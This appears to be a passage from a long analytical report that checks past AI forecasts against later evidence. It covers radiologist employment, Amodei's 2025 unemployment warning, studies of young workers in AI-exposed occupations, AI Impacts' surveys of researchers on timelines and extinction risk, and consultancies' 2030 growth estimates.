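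Both books recommend a basic income, so they differ less on policy than their subtitles suggest. The end of paid work might be a long holiday for someone with a secure income, but someone who depends on wages could lose her home. Frey and Osborne's calculation leaves out who would own the machines and how governments would share the proceeds, so it gives no reason to prefer either account.

The 9% estimate could be presented as reassuring. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job* (2016) continues "Well, probably not". That goes further than the estimate, which also concerned what machines could do rather than whom employers would dismiss.

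### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his remark at a machine-learning conference in Toronto, on 24 November 2016 according to Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist*. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed.

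Both deadlines have passed, and radiologists are doing very well, with average pay of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by May 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo is a single, unusually prominent hospital, but the American College of Radiology also expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years.

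By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped to develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

Demand for radiologists held up partly because they do more than read images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Most AI tools look for one condition or measure one organ, so a hospital can't rely on them for a full report on a scan. Somebody must also take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. And when reading a scan takes less time, doctors can order more scans, which an ageing population needs. If a general model could reliably read any scan, the narrowness of current tools would matter much less,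 and the other reasons might also weaken in time.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The Decoder quotes him saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

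That is a fair correction of the technical claim, but it doesn't justify the advice to stop training radiologists. Gans rightly separates the two. Even if software had read images better than radiologists by 2021, hospitals might still have needed new ones. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, while demand was still growing. The Stanford panel's more cautious forecast for radiology, published two months before Hinton spoke, has so far been much more accurate.

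### Amodei's warning of May 2025

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability, and "could" can mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty.

His unemployment figures are extreme by American standards. The rate was 4.2% when he spoke, and the top of his range would exceed both the 10% peak after the 2008 financial crisis and the peak of almost 15% in April 2020.

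If entry-level white-collar jobs made up an eighth of all employment, and half of them disappeared without any of the workers finding other jobs, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 10%. For unemployment to reach 20% in the same way, these jobs would have to make up a third of all employment. Amodei's upper figure of 20% therefore seems to require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too, or a recession.

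Some critics accused him of exaggerating to advertise his products. Axios noted that he had spent the same day on stage promoting a new model. But he also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic money. He said he wanted governments and companies to prepare.

Amodei described a scenario that was both hopeful and frightening, in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. Axios set this beside an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who used the lost occupation of lamplighter to reassure readers. Altman wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That may well be true, but prosperity in the distant future is little help to workers when they lose their jobs.

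Amodei's emphasis has since changed, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". That May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Someone who holds all three views could cite one of them whatever happens, so it is fairest to judge him on his May 2025 figures.

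Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with his employer's timetable. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers, though he did see weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations. He didn't expect AI to have made unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027.

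### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence on those young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll processor ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the index by Eloundou and colleagues.

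They found no sign of general displacement. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

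Close to half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not a fall in employment. Even if AI caused the entire 11% fall, that is still far from Amodei's halving. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations would have to drop by another 44% before May 2030 to reach half its November 2022 level.

Several details do point towards AI. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and was 15% in July 2025. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to assist their own work. Firms mainly hired fewer young people, and the number leaving changed little, so a count of layoffs would miss much of the change.

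Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and some of it emerged before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and a relatively high share of them are large. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

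The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also cites research on one online marketplace for freelancers, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. The effects may show up first among freelancers because they have no contract to protect them.

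### Was it remote work?

The shift to remote work also disrupted the jobs of young office workers shortly before ChatGPT appeared. When a team works from home, senior colleagues find it harder to supervise beginners, and beginners learn more slowly, so employers may prefer people who already know the job.

Lambert and Schindler tested this explanation with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hiring in their data fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%.

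The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work, which makes their effects hard to separate. The rank correlation between the two is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. When each kind of exposure is considered alone, a two-standard-deviation difference goes with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. They got similar results for remote work when they replaced exposure with firms' actual offers of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

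The timing supports them too. Junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, as Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), so ChatGPT can't have caused the initial decline. Temple University (2026) describes a working paper in which economist Joshua Mask finds no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

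But Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues also controlled for remote work, and their gap persisted. They counted how many young people had jobs, up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured juniors' share of hiring and stopped in 2025. Because the jobs exposed to AI and to remote work are so similar, the choice of measure and control can also affect which one appears to be the cause. The gap has kept widening, which is harder to explain by remote work because most of the move to working from home happened in 2020 and 2021, although employers may have taken years to change whom they hire.

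AI probably wasn't the original cause of the fall in junior hiring, but it is much less clear whether it has since become an important one. Remote work and AI may also have combined to reduce hiring. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate routine tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over. If so, it could be misleading to calculate separate shares of the fall for remote work and AI.

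The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) gives a different argument against blaming AI. Unemployment has risen over three years among young Americans both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that something broader has weakened the market for young workers. But a broader weakness doesn't explain why, within the same age group, employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in the others.

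Lambert and Schindler call their result "cause for optimism" because managers can learn to train people remotely, whereas they think a decline caused by AI would need more drastic policies. Their study doesn't rule out larger effects from AI after 2025.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). That is slightly lower than when Amodei gave his warning. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

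The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, and 178,000 people left the labour force in November. Fewer immigrants and more retirements also mean that the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep the rate low. A graduate who gives up looking and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed, so the rate is a poor guide to how graduates, the group most likely to be losing out to AI, are faring.

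White-collar job figures are mixed. Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026) reports nearly 7.4 million job openings, the most in over two years and mostly in white-collar sectors, but also a net loss of jobs in professional and business services during 2026. Financial firms employed 129,000 fewer people than in May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Higher interest rates could explain part of that decline. Procter & Gamble and Allstate have linked large job cuts to AI, at least indirectly. Marketplace quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, as saying that until then the companies blaming AI had mostly been in technology.

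For Amodei's lower figure to come true, the unemployment rate would have to rise by six percentage points in the three and a half years to May 2030. It rose by about that much between 2007 and 2009, and by more in two months of 2020, so a calm labour market in 2026 doesn't rule out such a rise. But a financial crisis and a pandemic caused those increases. If another recession took the rate to 10%, his figure would be right, but economists would still have to work out how much of the rise AI had caused.

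## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The date by which their combined answers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

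### Who received an invitation

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013, from which Bostrom took the 2040 estimate in *Superintelligence*. They wrote to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or one on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

These groups disagreed more about danger than about dates. People from the AGI conference gave an average probability of 24% that HLMI would lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run, while the most cited authors gave 8%. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, so their average isn't very reliable, but the results of such a survey clearly depend on whom the organisers invite.

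AI Impacts used a simpler rule. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and Grace and colleagues say this change had no notable effect on the opinions collected.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Median chance of extinction or similar |
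|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 | 5% (on a broader question) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, which reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

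### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Respondents answer each question about timing with three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take for the event to reach each one. The other half receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the survey.

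Three points don't say what the person thinks about the years in between, so AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around year t is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over more or fewer years. AI Impacts then averages the respondents' cumulative curves, which give the chance of arrival by each year, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

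Suppose there are only two respondents. Clara gives a task a 10% chance of being feasible within 4 years, 50% within 11 and 90% within 21. Dev answers 30, 100 and 235 years. A curve with k = 3 and θ = 4 fits Clara's answers closely, and one with k = 2 and θ = 60 fits Dev's. Their chances of arrival within t years are then

Clara: 1 − e^(−t/4) · (1 + t/4 + t²/32)

Dev: 1 − e^(−t/60) · (1 + t/60)

| Years from now | Clara | Dev | Average |
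|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 1% | 23% |
| 24 | 94% | 6% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast is 24 years, which would surprise both Clara, who expects the task to take much less time, and Dev, who expects it to take much more. Averaging their 50% dates instead would give about 56 years. So the 2047 date for HLMI isn't the view of a typical researcher, and combining the same answers differently could change it substantially. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it can represent the belief that machines will never do a task only as a very late date.

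AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. In 2023, even the format that produced the later date for HLMI put it 34 years away. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, so the format can't explain the whole change between those two rounds.

### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059, which the team later recalculated as 2060. The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the 2024 round, it moved another five years earlier.

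Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the 50% dates for those tasks moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Respondents evidently didn't estimate a date for HLMI by adding up the tasks machines still had to master. They may reasonably have decided that a single system could soon do many different things, as ChatGPT already seemed to, or that year's excitement may have affected their answers to the broadest question most.

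All three revisions moved the HLMI date earlier. If forecasters have already accounted for the progress they can foresee, surprises should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too little progress.

The dates for full automation of labour are much stranger. Respondents in 2023 put it 69 years after HLMI, and those in 2024 put it 56 years after, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should, by definition, be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The differences between the questions, mentioned in the first section, may explain part of the gap. Grace and colleagues suspect that people think of physical work when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task. Some respondents may also have predicted when employers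 would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

A separate survey from 2019 also suggests that respondents pay limited attention to definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. This is less demanding than requiring them to do every task, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, about the same date as AI Impacts got for the stricter definition in 2016 and 2022.

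In 2023 AI Impacts also asked which existing occupation would be among the last to become fully automatable. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientific jobs (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies delegate all their coding to AI systems. Programmers do more than write code, so the respondents could still be right about the whole occupation, but they don't seem to have expected AI to take over its central task so soon.

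Opinions about what would follow HLMI have hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. The surveys also presented the argument that AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median respondent thought it had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

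### Which milestones have arrived

The task forecasts are easier to check than those for HLMI. The table below lists seven tasks from the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and three from the 2023 round. A task counts as on time if machines managed it within a year of its 50% date.

| Task, close to the survey's wording | 50% date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
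| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Late. People were still beating the best programs at an annual contest in the early 2020s |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | Late. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it received data from the game rather than video and wasn't shown to beat the very best half the time |
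| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Late. Robots folded mixed laundry in demonstrations in 2024, but slowly |
| Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time. GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Early. GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
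| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Open. Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but that is one route |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model without help (2023 round) | by 2028 | Early. AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home (2023 round) | 2040 | Open |
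| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (2023 round) | 2042 | Open. An AI-written paper has passed review at a workshop |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Early. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 problems, against a top human score of 90 |

These verdicts involve some judgment. The Putnam result came out in November 2025, about 25 years ahead of the forecast, but DeepSeek tested its model after the problems had become public. The workshop paper, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes as an early proof of concept, came from a system that generated the research idea and ran the experiments itself. A workshop normally has a lower standard than its main conference, so on a strict reading the paper doesn't count as "high-quality".

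The verdict of "late" is debatable for two tasks, StarCraft II and Angry Birds, because the survey asked what laboratories could do rather than what they had done. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, after 2019, and no leading laboratory has made a serious effort at Angry Birds. Either task may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. If so, one or both could count as achieved, possibly on time, but they are late if a demonstration is required.

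If the researchers were well calibrated, machines should be able to do about half of the tasks by their 50% dates. Five tasks in the table had dates up to 2026, and machines demonstrably did two of them on time, about what good calibration would produce. But five tasks are far too few to establish good calibration, and another selection could give a different result.

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about written work, most of all mathematics. The Stanford panel made much the same mistake in 2016. Folding a shirt is difficult for a robot because cloth falls differently each time. Success at competition mathematics seemed far off to both experts and the public because the problems are hard for people, but they suit machines in some ways, since a proof is text and someone can check it.

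*Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, including a robot that could assemble any LEGO set and an AI-composed hit song. In 2023, AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Only 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds.

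### What respondents said about extinction

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst outcome was 5%. A similar question in the 2019 survey produced a median of 2%.

Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent to these questions saw one of three versions:

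| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The estimates in the two rows can't both be right, because the second is higher, and losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The second version probably drew a higher estimate because it named a specific way for things to go wrong, which makes a disaster easier to imagine.

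Some very high answers pull the means well above the medians. The median for the general question, in the first row, doubled to 10% in 2024, but the change was smaller than that suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and in 2023 between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least 10%. A few more people choosing 10% could therefore move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In 2024, across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

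Press reports have often left out the second half of the question, which covered permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Permanent disempowerment would be terrible, but people could survive it. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to separate the two, so these answers don't show how likely they thought extinction alone was.

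### Hope and fear in the same person

Many AI researchers expect AI to go well but also see a serious risk of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of this group, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, or roughly a third of all respondents. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

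A researcher can, without contradiction, expect AI to benefit humanity and also think there is a one in ten chance of something like extinction, so a journalist could accurately quote her as either an optimist or a pessimist. She might give 35% to extremely good outcomes, 30% to fairly good ones, 15% to neutral ones and 10% to each of the two bad categories.

Researchers' concern doesn't always rise when they expect faster progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put that probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions about extinction barely changed. ChatGPT seems to have led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but not to expect worse outcomes from it.

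Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. According to Portfolio, 34% of respondents in 2024 would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were faster over the next five years, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it kept its current speed. The proportion who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year. A larger share, 72%, wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

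Respondents also worried about less extreme dangers. In 2024, 83% said the possibility of AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer respondents, 46%, said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of written answers to an open question and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio reports that only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in that study named existential risk as their main concern. This is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' chief worry, but it doesn't show that they consider the risk negligible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about false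 information, which is already spreading. An open question also shows what people think of first, while AI Impacts asks for a probability that many respondents might never have considered otherwise.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey didn't take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. If so, the published estimates of danger are too high.

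Grace and colleagues reply that their response rate is ordinary. The median across 199 surveys in one analysis was 26%, but a rate of roughly 10% can be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They also found that most of the groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates, so the sample is less likely to be heavily skewed towards one group. This can't settle the objection, because two researchers of the same age, country and specialism may have opposite views about AI risk, and nobody knows the views of those who didn't reply.

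If 51% of the tenth of invited researchers who replied in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, the share among everyone invited could range from 5%, if none of the others would have done so, to 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is remotely plausible, but the range shows how much readers have to rely on the assumption that people who replied resemble people who didn't.

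There is some evidence of bias in each direction. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it, so if interest in the subject made people more likely to reply, the estimates are too high. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the leading companies. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the forecast dates earlier, though the effect on the extinction figures is harder to guess.

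*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a strongly self-selected group, the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, they gave a mean probability of 50.5% to a question about extinction or disempowerment. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% on a nearly identical question. The comparison is rough, because the audience weren't all AI experts and chose from ranges instead of writing in a number. Still, AI Impacts' respondents don't seem to have taken part because they were already alarmed about AI.

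### Wording and forecasting skill

The objection about wording is stronger for forecasts of dates than for estimates of extinction risk. Changing the format of the HLMI question doubled the forecast time until HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks added several decades. By contrast, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four different ways of asking about extinction-level outcomes produced similar answers. In 2023 their medians were all 5% or 10%.

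All four, however, ask for a probability without giving examples of how unlikely rare events are. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and the difference between two ways of asking was nearly a millionfold. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' quantitative training might protect them from so large an effect. They also argue that reflection alone doesn't lower estimates, because the people who had thought most about AI risk gave higher ones. This evidence is limited, since people who already consider a risk serious are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

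The last objection is that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in forecasting it. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, saying they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents and that the respondents' wide disagreement is evidence that many must be wrong. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2100, 0.225%, is far lower than the researchers', but the superforecasters' question excluded disempowerment and had a deadline, and their proven skill is in short-range forecasts.

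Grace and colleagues answer that researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, and that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when the errors are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel out guesses that are too late, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. The forecast for the Putnam contest averaged many researchers' guesses and was still about 25 years too late.

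## Forecasts of economic growth by 2030

Consultants, bankers and economists disagree widely about how much richer AI will make people. In 2017 the consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could raise world output in 2030 by up to 14%. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

All the best-known forecasters had something at stake. PwC sells advice on how a business can "capitalise" on AI, which is a question in the subtitle of its report *Sizing the prize* (2017). McKinsey Global Institute, which published *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), is the research arm of another consulting firm. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) for investors, and the bank disclosed that its analysts' pay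 depends partly on its profits. Acemoglu, who first circulated *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) in 2024, had no AI service to sell, but he had a public position to defend because he had recently co-written a book criticising the technology industry's choices.

| Forecast | Gain | Measured against | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Up to $15.7 trillion (14%) | World output in 2030 without new AI | 2017 to 2030 |
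| McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 | About $13 trillion (16%) | World output in 2018 | To 2030 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Almost $7 trillion (7%) | Annual world output | Ten years, starting when about half of businesses use generative AI |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | No more than 0.66% | American total factor productivity | Ten years |

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Labour productivity, which Hatzius and colleagues estimated, is output per hour of work. It can rise because companies buy more machines, even if total factor productivity stays the same, so the two aren't directly comparable.

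### How PwC and McKinsey reached their trillions

PwC simulated the world economy with and without new AI. Output grows about 3% a year without it, from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, and about 4% a year with it, reaching almost $130 trillion.

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains where the extra growth comes from. PwC's economists had no data on companies' use of AI, so they measured the software, databases, computer hardware and machinery that industries owned, mostly between 1997 and 2015, and estimated how much productivity rose when workers had more of this technology. They controlled for other equipment, research spending and education. In North America, 1% more of this technology per worker was associated with 0.51% more output per hour. In China the figure was 0.94%.

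In Chinese transport and logistics, a 1% increase in computers and machinery per worker was associated with a 1.14% increase in productivity. Taken literally, this means a haulage company that doubled its computers and machinery per worker would more than double its productivity (2^1.14 ≈ 2.2), which is hard to believe. China's economy was changing in many other ways in those years, and some of the growth attributed to the machines probably came from those changes.

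PwC expected 58% of the gain in 2030 to come from better products rather than from more productive workers. It predicted that AI would help companies tailor products to each buyer, that new companies would enter the market to sell them, and that competition would bring prices down. To estimate how much products would improve, PwC and the research organisation Fraunhofer rated nearly 300 possible uses of AI, so this part of the forecast depends heavily on their judgment.

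PwC also tried less favourable assumptions. Its lowest result, $11.2 trillion, came from assuming that the world would take until 2040 to reach the level of adoption that the main forecast expected by 2030. Other scenarios changed the timing of adoption within the period, or how much consumers valued better products. None of the scenarios tested a weaker link between technology and productivity, so the range from $11.2 trillion to $15.7 trillion is a poor guide to how wrong the forecast might be.

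McKinsey's researchers simulated how quickly companies would adopt five kinds of AI, such as computer vision and virtual assistants. They added the gains from automation and new products, then allowed for the costs of the transition, including disruption to workers. They estimated that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth each year. McKinsey's 16% is larger than PwC's 14% only because McKinsey divided its $13 trillion by the smaller economy of 2018. As a share of PwC's 2030 baseline, $13 trillion would be about 11%.

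Both groups expected slow progress at first. McKinsey Global Institute thought AI's contribution to growth could be at least three times as large by 2030 as over the first five years, and warned against taking a slow start as proof that the effect would be limited. This expectation is reasonable, since companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, but it also means that disappointing figures in the mid-2020s would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

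### Goldman's ten years have no start date

Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States. They classed 13 of 39 kinds of work activity as exposed to AI, and assumed that AI could do those tasks up to a moderate level of difficulty. They judged that AI would probably replace 7% of workers and assist another 63%.

Hatzius and colleagues calculated from this that American labour productivity could grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, which would double its recent pace. Even if AI displaced no workers, the boost would be 1.2 points, because they assumed that the workers AI assists would become much more productive. They based this on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew two to three percentage points a year faster. Early adopters may be unusually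 well run, so other companies might gain less.

The ten years start when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. Hatzius and colleagues note that electric motors and personal computers took about 20 years from the breakthrough to reach that level. A similar delay would put most of the gain well after 2030. They also gave a range of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points and left the estimate out of the bank's baseline forecasts because it was too uncertain.

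Hatzius and colleagues put the worldwide productivity boost at 1.4 points a year, which would compound to about 15% over ten years. They don't spell out why output would rise by only 7%, about half as much.

Goldman Sachs' later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* predicted that AI would have a measurable effect on American output from 2027 and add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. That figure is much lower than the earlier 1.5 points, and the dates make the forecast easier to check.

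### From "up to" to "will"

PwC launched its report at a World Economic Forum meeting in June 2017. In *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*, an article on the forum's website, Chainey (2017) wrote that world output "will be 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI", though PwC had written "up to" 14%. The headline could also be misread as a forecast of total growth. PwC expected the world economy to grow by $39 trillion between 2016 and 2030 even without new AI.

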